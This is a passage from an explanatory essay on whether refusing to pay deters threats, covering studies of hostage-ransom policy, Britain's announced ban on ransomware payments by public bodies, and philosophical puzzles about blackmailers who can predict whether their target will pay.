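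### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

In 2012 David Cohen, an American Treasury official, said recent trends appeared to show that hostage takers were avoiding Americans and Britons because they expected no ransom. Patrick Brandt, Justin George and Todd Sandler, who had helped build the 1988 model, tested this claim in a 2016 study, which Jenkins describes in detail. They used records of kidnappings from 1978 to 2013 to compare the United States and Britain with two groups: the rest of the European Union, and ten countries known for making concessions (Austria, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland). The two groups overlap heavily, so they do not provide independent tests.

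The table shows how often kidnappers obtained a concession.

| Nationality of hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

In the earlier period, kidnappers won concessions more often for Americans than for citizens of the ten countries known for making them. Some of these concessions came from other governments and some from Washington. A kidnapper who went by this record rather than by speeches would have had no reason to avoid Americans until after 2001. Even then, kidnappers won concessions in about one case in nine for Americans, compared with one in four for citizens of the ten countries. That difference matters only to kidnappers who need a success rate somewhere between those two to make a kidnapping worthwhile. A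 group will attack at either rate if it gains enough from publicity, and may attack at neither if it faces effective police.

Brandt and his co-authors used a Bayesian Poisson change-point model, which treats the number of kidnappings each month as a random count around an underlying rate and estimates when that rate shifted. They then examined how the rate changed after kidnappers had won concessions. They estimated that these successes led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period since 1978. Horner (2016), in *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, reports Sandler's own interpretation that a government that gives in to get one person back can expect about one more to be taken.

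These percentages compare what happened with what the model implies would have happened under another policy, not the number of American victims with the number of European ones. The United States had 84 victims in the study's data after 2001, more than any other country. Sandler told Horner that Americans would be the main target whatever their government did. In his view, concessions would have raised the number further.

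The estimate could also reflect a kidnapping group's growing strength. As a group grows stronger, it may both seize more people and extract more concessions, which would make the concessions seem to cause the kidnappings. Location raises a similar difficulty, because al-Qaeda's kidnappers, as Jenkins points out, worked in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans or Britons.

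*Negotiating with Terrorists* (2019) covers 1,435 hostage events in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005, and links the share of successful negotiations to the later intensity of terrorism. The relationship is not linear, so a government cannot assume that every additional concession does the same damage.

### Doubts about the protection

In New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), by contrast, Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. They compiled public information on 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates had taken since 2001, including 225 Americans, 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons. They attributed most of the kidnappings to general instability in countries such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

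Raw totals are weak evidence about deterrence because nobody knows how many people of each nationality the kidnappers could have reached. Dividing the totals by 2010 home populations gives about 0.7 hostages per million people for the United States, 2.2 each for France and Britain, and 2.5 for Italy. On this measure Americans look well protected, but Britons, whose government also refuses to pay, look no safer than the French. Home population is a poor substitute for the number of aid workers, journalists and contractors in a war zone, so neither comparison is conclusive, and a different denominator could easily reverse the result.

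Jenkins also doubts that the policy protects Americans. He counted 356 kidnappings of Americans in the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database between 1970 and 2016, an average of about eight a year, and saw no clear pattern. He thinks the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is stronger than the evidence that refusals prevent it, though he admits to being on "soft ground". Concessions could encourage kidnapping even if refusals don't prevent it, because a ransom pays for the next operation and advertises the method, while a kidnapper who is refused one may still gain other rewards.

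The harm that refusing does to hostages is easier to see. New America found that jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from the European Union (excluding Britain), 33% of the Britons and 25% of the Americans. Captors murdered 90 Western hostages, of whom 41 were American and 14 British. In Syria, the Islamic State (ISIS) murdered three of its four American hostages, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of its 16 continental European hostages.

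Some of this difference would probably exist under any policy, since jihadist groups were at war with the United States. Jenkins cites a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton at West Point, which found that jihadists executed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of their other Western hostages. Loertscher and Milton also note that jihadists regard France as an enemy, yet released French hostages far more often than American ones.

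A rough calculation can combine the two sets of findings. Suppose jihadists seize 100 citizens of a country that refuses to pay. At the American rate, 25 regain their freedom and 75 do not. If the country made concessions instead, and kidnappings rose by 87%, jihadists would seize 187 people. At the European rate, about 36 would not regain their freedom. Refusal would therefore spare 87 people from being kidnapped but leave 39 more dead or in captivity. To avoid increasing the number dead or in captivity, refusal would have to prevent about three in four kidnappings, and the 87% estimate implies that it prevents just under half.

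This calculation is unfair to the policy in some respects. It counts the whole difference in release rates against the policy, applies an estimate for all terrorist kidnappings to those by jihadists, and leaves out what kidnappers do with the money. The last omission matters more for some groups than for others. Ransoms made up no more than an estimated 4% of ISIS's income in 2014, according to New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, while Jenkins describes them as a principal source of funds for al-Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen.

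France is a partial test of what happens when a government hardens its policy. After a failed rescue in 2010, President Sarkozy resolved to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America counts 16 French hostages who died, 12 of them after that change, some during rescues or in reprisal for them. But France still made some payments, including to ISIS in 2014, so kidnappers still had reason to expect money.

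### Why kidnappers may not respond to the policy

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Brandt and his co-authors estimated how kidnappings change after concessions, while Mellon and his colleagues compared totals across countries and included hostages held by pirates. Concessions could increase kidnappings even if the totals by nationality showed no pattern. But there are also reasons to expect a weak effect, which correspond to the conditions for deterrence in the first section.

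Kidnappers who do not know a victim's nationality cannot take the hostage policy of the victim's government into account. Loertscher and Milton concluded that nationality affects what happens to hostages but does not seem to affect who becomes one, because groups often seize whoever happens to be there. In some countries, criminal gangs kidnap people and sell them to terrorists. These gangs may know nothing about foreign governments' hostage policies, and they can profit from an American captive as long as a buyer wants one for any purpose, including a filmed execution.

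Many groups also want something other than money. According to *Four Myths About Ransoms*, the first demands in most terrorist kidnappings are political, and a request for ransom usually comes later as a fallback. ISIS held 17 hostages in Syria for many months before it demanded any ransom. It then reportedly asked for €100 million for the American journalist James Foley, a sum so large that the group may not have expected payment. Jenkins adds that hostages can shield a group from bombing and raise its standing among rivals. Some groups make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can kill the hostage and blame the government.

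Secret deals make it hard for both kidnappers and researchers to tell who has paid. Qatar negotiated the release of the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis from al-Qaeda's Syrian affiliate in 2014. Everyone involved denied that anyone had paid a ransom, but Qatar had reportedly brokered payments for European hostages, so kidnappers could have suspected that someone had paid for Curtis too. Some terrorists have even believed that rescues and escapes were disguised deals. If kidnappers think that someone usually pays for Americans, and European governments deny paying for Europeans, American and European targets look more alike than their governments' official policies suggest. Any deterrent effect of refusing to pay would then be harder to detect by comparing countries.

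### Taking away the family's ability to pay

A kidnapper who expects a government to refuse may demand ransom from someone else. Argentina's government took a hard line in the early 1970s, and the country's urban guerrillas began to kidnap company executives instead. According to Jenkins, ransom demands there rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A single kidnapping could bring in more than $1 million, an amount that Uruguay's Tupamaro guerrillas had needed about 30 bank robberies to get.

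Italy tried to stop private ransom payments directly with Law 82 of 1991, which required magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person and close relatives. Like the time lock on a bank vault, the law is meant to keep the family from reaching the money even if they want to pay. A kidnapper can also learn of the law before he chooses a victim. In principle, this meets the credibility condition better than a minister's promise does, because no official has to decide whether to make an exception for a particular hostage.

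Jenkins writes that Italy and Colombia outlawed ransom payments for a time "with little apparent effect", and that such bans brought no discernible decline in kidnappings. He thinks they may simply drive negotiations underground. A family can borrow from friends or use money held abroad, and it may hide the kidnapping from the police so that nobody freezes its accounts. That secrecy would preserve the kidnapper's chance of payment and give him a head start, so a badly enforced freeze could make kidnapping safer. Still, the trend alone cannot establish the law's effect, because we don't know how many kidnappings Italy would have had without it.

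Jenkins thinks catching kidnappers and breaking up their groups matters more than any policy on payment. American families routinely pay ransoms in domestic kidnappings, sometimes with the FBI's help, yet the crime is rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers and the courts punish them severely. In Lapan and Sandler's terms, a low enough chance of success and a large enough loss from failure deter kidnappers even if they are sure the family would pay.

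### Prisoner exchanges and wrongful detention

The United States has always exchanged prisoners with its enemies in wartime, and its no-concessions policy never covered such exchanges. In 2014 it released five Taliban prisoners in return for Sergeant Bowe Bergdahl. American officials distinguish captured soldiers from kidnapped civilians, and the Taliban from organisations that the United States lists as terrorist. Jenkins doubts that terrorists follow these distinctions and suspects that outsiders see them as inconsistency.

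The exception has grown more important as foreign governments have detained Americans to use them in bargaining. These governments usually present the detention as an ordinary arrest, which makes it hard to tell a threat from law enforcement. The Levinson Act of 2020 therefore gives the Secretary of State criteria for deciding whether a detention is wrongful, including whether its purpose is to extract concessions. Detentions judged wrongful go to a special envoy, who works to bring the detainees home.

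The United States has often traded prisoners to free Americans held by other governments. In December 2022 it exchanged the arms dealer Viktor Bout for the basketball player Brittney Griner, whom Russia had imprisoned on drug charges. In a larger exchange in August 2024, Russia freed the journalist Evan Gershkovich and others, and Germany released Vadim Krasikov, whom a Berlin court had convicted of murder. In July 2025, Venezuela freed ten American citizens and residents in a deal that sent home about 250 Venezuelans whom the United States had deported to a prison in El Salvador.

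Alongside these exchanges, the United States has tried to deter detention with penalties. An executive order of July 2022 authorised sanctions against people involved in hostage taking or wrongful detention. Another, in September 2025, allowed the Secretary of State to designate a country a state sponsor of wrongful detention, which can bring sanctions and restrictions on travel there with an American passport. A government that expects such penalties needs a larger concession, or a better chance of getting one, before detention is worthwhile. But the penalties have to outweigh the record of successful trades, which every such government can see because the released prisoners come home in public.

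## Laws that forbid ransomware payments

Criminals use ransomware to encrypt or steal an organisation's data, then demand money to restore the files or keep the data private. On 3 December 2026 the British government announced that it would forbid public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure to pay, much as Italy froze families' assets so that they could not pay kidnappers. In principle, criminals can learn from a ban on payment that a target will refuse, and be deterred before they attack, though many may not check.

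### What Britain has announced

According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the ban would cover the whole public sector (including hospitals, schools and councils) and providers of critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. Government departments already have a policy of not paying, so the change matters most for local bodies and for private companies that run infrastructure. Other private companies could still pay. Eastern Eye reports that the government considers it disproportionate to ban payments by all of them. It also reports that the rules should cover extortion over stolen data even when the victim's computers still work.

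Medium and large businesses would have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and tell the authorities if they pay, according to CNA's *Britain to ban ransom payments, tighten cyberattack reporting rules*. Smaller firms could report voluntarily. Organisations that break the payment ban could face fines or other sanctions, but the government has not published the amounts or explained how it would enforce these penalties.

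The measures are not yet law. The government intends to put them in a National Security Bill. Martin (2026), in *UK’s long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, expected ministers to introduce the bill in 2027. The action plan, which should set out the policy in more detail, had not appeared when the government announced the ban. Ministers promised it for the following week, and officials had told Martin they were aiming for 9 December. The government had already missed target dates at the end of 2025, in July 2026 and in mid-November.

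The government planned to consult on the ban in mid-2024, but a general election came first. The 2026 King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws, did not mention the ban, and Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* suggested that the idea had lost momentum. A criminal who followed these events would have had little reason to treat British hospitals differently from other hospitals.

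The government calls the ban the first of its kind, but North Carolina and Florida have forbidden public authorities to pay ransoms since 2022, according to IT-Administrator's *UK*. It is unclear whether attacks on public bodies in those states fell as a result. To find out, researchers would need to compare the change in attacks after 2022 with the change in similar states that had no ban, because better security or a police operation against a large gang could reduce attacks everywhere.

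### The government's case

Jamie MacColl, who studies ransomware at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, summarised the official reasoning in TechInformed's *UK ransomware payment ban divides opinion*: "We can’t arrest our way out of the problem," but "we can stop the flow of money."

The Home Office consulted the public from January to April 2025. In *Ransomware legislative proposals* (2025), published that July, the UK government argued that criminals would have less reason to attack organisations that are banned from paying, and less money to spend on attacking anyone else. A ban reduces criminals' income if victims obey it, but it deters attacks only if criminals also know which organisations it covers and choose their targets accordingly.

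The consultation drew 273 responses, of which 233 followed the survey format. Among those who answered the survey, 72% supported the ban, 23% opposed it, and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. Belief in this deterrent effect was more common among respondents from the public sector and critical infrastructure (79%) than among others (54%). Respondents chose whether to take part, and none had seen a national ban in operation, so these figures are evidence of support for the policy but only weak evidence of how criminals would react.

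About 43% of respondents wanted exceptions to the ban and 40% wanted none. Half thought it should extend further, including a quarter who favoured a ban across the whole economy.

The government also proposed that victims outside the ban should have to notify it before paying. Officials could block a payment that might reach a sanctioned group or break terrorism-finance law. Otherwise, the victim would decide. Support for applying this to everyone outside the ban was 47%, with 44% against. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the December announcement did not mention the idea.

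### How few victims need to pay

The break-even rate from the first section, (k + c)/(D + k), shows how far a ban would have to lower the share of victims who pay. The cost of carrying out the threat, k, is almost zero for a ransomware gang, which only has to leave the files locked, whereas a kidnapper who kills a hostage risks a longer sentence. If k is set to zero, the break-even rate is c/D, the cost of the attack divided by the payment.

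Suppose, for illustration, that an attack costs $20,000, including a share of what the gang spends on failed attempts, and that the ransom is $500,000. The gang breaks even if 4% of victims pay. The next table shows how this break-even rate changes with the ransom and the cost of an attack.

| Payment | Break-even rate if an attack costs $20,000 | Break-even rate if an attack costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
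| $50,000 | 40% | 10% |
| $100,000 | 20% | 5% |
| $500,000 | 4% | 1% |
| $2,000,000 | 1% | 0.25% |

Ransomware payments fell for the second year in a row in 2025, to about $820 million, and fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* reports these estimates from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. If 30% of victims paid $500,000 each, the gang in the example would collect an average of $150,000 per attack and keep $130,000 after costs. The payment rate would have to fall to 4% before attacks stopped being profitable. If the typical payment were only $50,000, the gang would lose money at a 30% payment rate.

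Both estimates have large gaps. Tracing finds only payments to accounts that analysts have linked to criminals, so the total can rise when they identify more accounts. The payment rate also depends on how many victims refused to pay, but many victims never report an attack. The true rate is higher than 30% if most of these missing victims paid, and lower if most restored their files without paying. The worldwide average also doesn't show how often British councils pay. When the government made its announcement, 2026 had not ended, so there could be no annual figure for that year.

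Payments also fell in 2024, before any British ban. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy*, the report by MacColl, Mott and Ellis (2025) on a RUSI workshop, attributes the decline to police operations and better preparation by organisations. Both can also raise the cost of an attack, whereas a ban affects only the chance of payment. Automation would lower that cost. If artificial intelligence cut it from $20,000 to $5,000, a gang seeking $500,000 would break even if one victim in a hundred paid, rather than one in 25.

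Extortion over stolen data is even harder to deter, because the gang may be able to sell the data if the victim refuses to pay. If the data sold for $5,000, k would become −$5,000 and the break-even rate in the main example would fall from 4% to about 3%. If it sold for more than $20,000, the attack would make money even if nobody paid a ransom.

### Why organisations buy too few backups

An organisation with good backups loses little by refusing to pay a ransom, and its refusal also protects other organisations by lowering the average return on an attack. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models this as a game in which organisations decide how much to invest in backups, an attacker decides how hard to attack and what ransom to demand, and the victims then decide whether to pay.

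In a simplified example with hypothetical numbers, each organisation has a 2% chance of an attack each year. An attack causes $200,000 of disruption whatever the victim does. A victim without backups must also either pay a $500,000 ransom or lose files worth $800,000, while one with backups can restore the files for $15,000. Backups cost $12,000 a year.

An organisation without backups pays the ransom if attacked. Its expected loss is 2% of $700,000, or $14,000 a year. If it alone buys backups, it spends $12,000 and still expects to lose 2% of $215,000, for a total of $16,300. It therefore does better without them, and so does every other organisation in the same position. But if all of them bought backups, no victim would pay a ransom of more than $15,000, which is less than the $20,000 an attack costs the criminal. He would stop attacking, and each organisation would spend $12,000 instead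 of losing $14,000.

A ban changes this calculation even if criminals ignore it. An organisation that is forbidden to pay and has no backups now expects to lose 2% of $1 million, or $20,000 a year. Backups reduce its total cost to $16,300, so it buys them. Jen Ellis, a co-author of the RUSI report and a member of the Ransomware Task Force, an expert group, told the BBC that a ban could push organisations to prepare better, though Eastern Eye reports that she doubted it would stop the attacks.

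The incentive to buy backups weakens if the ban succeeds in reducing attacks. If the yearly risk fell to 1%, the same organisation would expect to lose $10,000 without backups and to spend $14,150 with them, so it would stop buying them and be badly exposed to the few attacks that still came. A school with no money to spare may not buy backups at any level of risk, and then the ban raises its losses without improving its defences.

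### Attackers who do not choose their victims

RUSI's February 2025 workshop had 38 participants, mostly senior people from infrastructure companies, law firms, insurers and businesses that help victims recover. Many doubted that the ban would deter attacks, because most ransomware gangs break in wherever they find a weakness. MacColl and colleagues cite a 2023 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, which found that attackers gain most of their initial access opportunistically. One participant added that criminals would probably not know how Britain defines critical infrastructure.

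For such an attacker, the relevant payment rate is the average across everyone he might hit. Workshop participants thought Britain probably had a single-digit percentage of the world's ransomware victims. Suppose it has 5%, and the ban covers one in five British victims. If 30% of all victims used to pay and every covered victim now refuses, the worldwide rate falls to 29.7%. The gang in the example would lose $1,500 of the $150,000 it expects from each attack.

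Once inside a network, however, a gang usually has time to look around and find out whose it is before locking any files. According to SecurityWeek, an earlier RUSI study of cyber insurance found evidence that criminals used stolen insurance policies to set higher demands, but judged claims that they deliberately sought out insured firms to be overstated. Criminals therefore sometimes consider a victim's ability to pay, but they may do so only after they have broken in.

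That timing reduces the ban's effect but does not eliminate it. Suppose the gang spends $15,000 of its $20,000 getting into a hospital's network. It then has only $5,000 left to spend, so it will go ahead if it sees more than a 1% chance of a $500,000 payment. But if it has access to ten networks and staff to exploit only three, it has to choose, and a hospital that cannot legally pay becomes a poor choice. The ban would protect hospitals most from gangs that have access to more networks than they can exploit.

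### Moving the attacks elsewhere

If a payment ban covers hospitals but not manufacturers, gangs may attack manufacturers instead. Several respondents to the consultation expected criminals to shift towards organisations outside the new rules, and a sales executive at the security company OPSWAT made the same prediction to Infosecurity Magazine. Smaller private firms could suffer most because they often have weaker defences and less money for recovery.

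The worry that a ban will divert attacks is hard to reconcile with the claim that criminals attack at random. A ban can deter attacks on hospitals or divert them to manufacturers only if criminals can tell which organisations it covers. If they can, it gives hospitals some protection but exposes private firms to more attacks. Random attacks and diversion can occur together when some gangs select their victims and others do not, but a large diversion requires many criminals to be selective.

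An attack diverted from a hospital to a manufacturer may still do less harm, since a manufacturer can lose weeks of production but a hospital may have to delay treatment. That was part of the government's reason for starting with essential services. Some gangs may also find that the remaining targets pay too little to be worth the effort, so some of the attacks that the ban prevents may not reappear elsewhere.

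Suppliers complicate this defence of the ban, because if the law covers hospitals but not their suppliers, criminals can disrupt a hospital by attacking a supplier that is free to pay. In June 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a medical testing company, delayed thousands of outpatient appointments and non-emergency procedures at London hospitals. In the consultation, 62% of respondents wanted to include suppliers of public bodies and infrastructure operators. Others warned that these supply chains are hard to define and contain many small firms. The UK government said in 2025 that it was still considering how to treat them.

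Extending the ban to the whole economy would close the gap within Britain and give criminals a simpler rule to learn, because they would only need to know that a victim was British. But it would also forbid a private company to pay even when refusing might bankrupt it. Gangs could still turn to victims abroad, so MacColl and colleagues suggest that the ban's effectiveness may depend on other countries adopting their own.

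### Secret payments and exceptions

A ban changes a gang's expectations only if victims obey it. Lawyers and incident responders at the workshop thought some large private infrastructure companies would try to pay through subsidiaries or offices in other countries. In the running example, the break-even payment rate is 4%, so attacks would stay profitable if one in twenty led to a secret payment.

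The penalty therefore has to outweigh what a victim would save by paying. A power company might lose $5 million by refusing a demand but be able to end the attack for $500,000. Paying would save it $4.5 million, so the expected penalty must exceed that. If investigators detect half of all secret payments, the fine would have to be above $9 million. A large penalty could also discourage victims from asking the police for help, as some respondents to the consultation warned.

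The British government can make secret payments harder by acting against the firms that arrange them. It has discussed with banks who should be liable for processing an illegal payment. Brokers and insurers handle many cases and have licences or reputations to lose, so they may obey the law even when a desperate client wants to pay. A company's foreign office may still find a broker outside British jurisdiction.

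Governments face a harder choice when refusing to pay could lead to deaths. Ministers would have to decide whether to uphold their own rule once they knew who the victims were, like a government that has promised not to bargain for hostages. At the time of the workshop, the Home Office would not discuss possible exemptions. A written exemption for threats to life would let ministers avoid breaking their own law, but MacColl and colleagues report a concern that criminals would cite it to insist that a victim could pay.

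An exemption would also reward criminals for doing more damage. Mondaq's *UK government looks set to introduce ransomware payment ban and mandatory reporting* warns that attackers might conclude they need to launch more serious attacks so that their victims qualify for an exception. An exemption that applied to 5% of attacks would already exceed the 4% break-even rate, and a gang could raise that share by targeting emergency care. Ministers could make exemptions rarer by requiring high-level approval for each payment, as one respondent suggested, but officials would have to decide within hours while patients were waiting.

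### Hospitals that can no longer pay

Refusing to pay does harm from the first attack after the ban takes effect, while any deterrence may take months to develop. Gangs must first learn that covered organisations will refuse, and some may test the law by attacking them. Hospitals and their patients would be harmed in the meantime.

Suppose ten hospitals a year each face a $500,000 ransom demand, and refusing to pay causes each of them $5 million of harm. If payment restored everything immediately, paying every time would cost $5 million in total, as much as a single refusal. A ban on payments would have to prevent more than nine of the ten attacks to leave the hospitals better off.

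Payment rarely works so well. BCLP's *From target to fortress* reports that members of the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international forum of governments, endorsed guidance in 2024 warning that paying does not guarantee data recovery or an end to the attack. If payment avoids only half of the harm, each attack costs a paying hospital $3 million, made up of the $500,000 ransom and $2.5 million of remaining damage. Ten attacks then cost $30 million, as much as six refusals, so the ban would need to prevent just over four attacks in ten instead of more than nine. The case for the ban therefore depends heavily on how often and how quickly payment restores a hospital's systems.

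Help with recovery would make refusing to pay less damaging, whether or not the ban deterred anyone. Some workshop participants considered more support essential for a ban, because schools, councils and small businesses often cannot afford to rebuild their systems. They noted that the British state offered very limited financial help or technical support after an attack, even to public bodies. The £90 million that the Cabinet Office announced alongside the ban will help small and medium-sized businesses use government cyber security services, but most of these businesses, unlike hospitals, would still be allowed to pay. The government has allocated other money to national cyber defences, but this does not commit it to getting a particular hospital running again.

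### Who would see the reports

The planned reporting duty would create a record of attacks and payments. Australia consulted on a payment ban but has instead required companies to report ransom payments since May 2025, according to IT-Administrator. Participants at RUSI's workshop preferred reporting to the other British proposals, and many thought it should come first because nobody had a reliable count of ransomware attacks in Britain.

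Reports to the government do not by themselves show criminals how victims behave, but published totals would. A gang already knows how many of its own victims paid, probably better than any ministry does, so it would learn more about other gangs' victims. Newcomers could use the totals to decide whether to start. Totals showing that almost nobody in a sector paid could discourage attacks on it, while totals showing that most victims paid would attract criminals to it.

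Naming individual organisations would have a stronger effect. Some respondents to the consultation proposed public registers of organisations that had promised to comply with the ban, or of those that had paid. An organisation would risk public embarrassment by breaking its promise, which would make its refusal more credible. A register of payers might shame others into refusing, but it would also show criminals which victims had given in before.

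In surveys by security vendors, many firms that paid a ransom say criminals attacked them again. These surveys cannot show that the payment caused the second attack. Poor security makes a firm both more likely to need to pay and easier to break into again, and the same intruder may have kept his access. Vendors also have a commercial interest in alarming results. A better test would compare firms that paid with similar firms that refused, and record whether later attackers knew about the payment.

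Mandatory reports could supply the data for such a comparison if firms report honestly. They could also help test the ban if the government starts collecting them early enough to know how common attacks were before the ban took effect. The figures ministers cited in December, including the £15 billion yearly cost to British organisations, cannot serve as that baseline because they cover every kind of cyberattack. The announced reporting duty applies to medium and large businesses, so the government would also need a separate count of attacks on hospitals, schools and councils to find out whether criminals had begun to leave them alone.

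## A blackmailer who can predict whether the target will pay

Kidnappers and ransomware gangs often cannot tell whether a particular target will pay. Several philosophers have considered a threatener who can predict this accurately. Unlike a challenger in the chain-store game, such a threatener needs no record of past fights, and knows what the target would do in the last encounter as well as in the first. This threatener would not threaten anyone who was going to refuse. Philosophers disagree about whether the target should still refuse if a threat arrives anyway.

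### Two people, a bomb and a coconut

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined people who are transparent: they cannot lie convincingly, perhaps because someone has invented a cheap and accurate lie detector. They also never do anything they believe will be worse for themselves. A person among them gains by becoming what Parfit called a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats even when this hurts him. The others can see that he has changed, so they believe his threats. He can demand the largest share of any joint profit, or even make others his slaves by threatening to destroy them along with himself.

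The defence is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, even when refusing will be worse for him. A threat-fulfiller's new disposition makes him carry out the threats he has made, but he still makes a threat only when he expects to gain from it, so he leaves a threat-ignorer alone.

Parfit put two such people on a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island. By threatening again and again to explode it, he forces the other to work for him. The captive cannot escape by killing him, because the bomb goes off unless the captor regularly dials a secret number. Then the captive manages to turn himself into a threat-ignorer. The captor sees this and stops making threats. (He could have prevented the escape by threatening beforehand to ignore any such change, but he did not think of it.)

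Later, the captor wants a coconut that his former captive has just picked. In a moment of forgetfulness, he repeats his old threat to blow them both up. The former captive refuses, as he is now disposed to do, and the captor sets off the bomb.

Parfit thought it was rational for the captive to change his disposition, because the change carried only a small risk and made his escape from slavery almost certain. But he thought refusing to hand over the coconut was irrational, since it was disastrous for the man who refused and better for nobody. On his view, a person can therefore have good reason to become someone who will act irrationally, and the benefits of a disposition do not show that the acts it leads to are rational.

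### Gauthier's case for following through

David Gauthier, a philosopher who wanted to show that self-interested people have reason to keep their agreements, argued instead that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it.

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, defends this kind of reasoning with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and his neighbour's in a fortnight, and both would do better by harvesting together. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once his neighbour has helped him, he will gain nothing by helping in return. If he expects to decide on that basis when the time comes, he cannot sincerely promise to help. His neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and so doesn't help him, and both harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer should judge whole courses of action. The best course he can choose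 is to make a sincere promise and keep it, which gives him a reason to help even after he has been helped.

A target could reason in the same way about threats, because a transparent person may do best by resolving to refuse and then refusing. But the farmer who keeps his word is still better off than if he had harvested alone, whereas the man killed over a coconut might have done better by remaining a slave.

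That difference led Gauthier to change his position, as Parfit (2001) describes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*. At first Gauthier accepted that the islander should refuse and die, because the islander had good reason to acquire the disposition to refuse. Gauthier later added that the islander must still have reason to believe that acquiring it made his life go better. The fatal threat shows that it did not, so on this version the islander may give up the coconut.

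Parfit then changed the example so that the islander would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer. His disposition has been good for him overall, so Gauthier's revised rule again implies that he should refuse. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed and will soon free him if he hands over the coconut. It is hard to see why a benefit he has already received should give him a reason to die now.

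Gauthier could have required the disposition to be beneficial when the agent acts on it. The islander could then save himself, but the farmer could also stop being trustworthy once his own crops were in, and Gauthier would lose his argument for keeping promises. Such a rule would also weaken deterrence. If a transparent target will give in whenever refusing becomes disastrous, a threatener can see this and make a threat that is disastrous enough. Gauthier pointed out that adding exceptions to a disposition to ignore threats could make it less valuable in advance.

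Parfit's other main example comes from Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber realises that threats are useless. While drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such crazy acts are useful because they convince the robber. Parfit therefore supposed that the robber had watched the man take the drug and already knew its effects. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, yet on Gauthier's view it is still rational, because it results from a state that was useful to be in.

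The two also disagreed about nuclear deterrence. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to intend to retaliate, it must be rational to retaliate after deterrence has failed, since nobody can consistently adopt a policy and reject the acts it requires. The philosopher David Lewis accepted that the intention could be rational but denied that the retaliation would be. Parfit sided with Lewis, arguing that deterrence requires the intention to retaliate but not the retaliation itself, which never happens if deterrence succeeds.

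This argument is strong if a person can form an intention while believing that it would be irrational to act on it. If he cannot, he may have to change his beliefs about rationality before he can deter anyone. Parfit allowed for this but pointed out that a belief can be useful without being true.

### A letter that only payers receive

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Yudkowsky and Soares, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a new rule for making decisions. They reach a conclusion close to Gauthier's and name him as a forerunner, but they do not ask the agent to acquire a disposition in advance. One of their test cases is mechanical blackmail, which Soares and a colleague, Fallenstein, had described in 2015.

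A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish it, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she starts the program, she cannot stop it. She can predict the target's behaviour perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the target will pay. The program then sends the target a letter. Should a target who receives the letter pay?

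Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would have the best effects. The blackmailer has already made her prediction and started the program, and the agent can't change either. Paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, so the agent pays. The blackmailer sent the letter because she foresaw this reasoning. Evidential decision theory, the main rival, recommends the act that the agent would be most glad to learn it had performed. An agent who follows this theory also pays, because the program is already running.

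Functional decision theory treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure, and someone else may also have worked out that output. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but if both work properly they give the same answer to the same sum. The agent therefore asks which output of its procedure would lead to the best result, and it refuses to pay. The blackmailer will have predicted the refusal and sent no letter, so the agent loses nothing. If the procedure's response to a letter were to pay, she would have predicted payment and sent one, and the agent would lose $1,000.

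When the causal agent considers refusing, it imagines that the letter still arrived and the secret comes out, which contradicts its knowledge that the blackmailer predicts perfectly. The functional agent imagines that the letter never came, which contradicts what it knows if it is holding the letter. But a perfect predictor never writes to the functional agent, so that agent never actually has to refuse.

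A causal agent who saw the problem coming would pay to bind itself to refuse, as long as it could do so before the blackmailer made her prediction. It would then be as safe as the functional agent, which does not need anything like Schelling's enforceable bet. Both agents are safe only because the blackmailer acts on her prediction, and they would have no advantage against someone who made threats regardless of what she predicted.

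Causal and evidential agents respond differently in a related problem. A homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she will not. The letter explains this rule. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be good news about the house. Causal and functional agents both refuse, because paying does not affect whether there are termites. Refusing costs the homeowner nothing because the predictor causes no damage, whereas in mechanical blackmail, refusing after a mistaken prediction costs $1,000,000.

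### How accurate the predictor has to be

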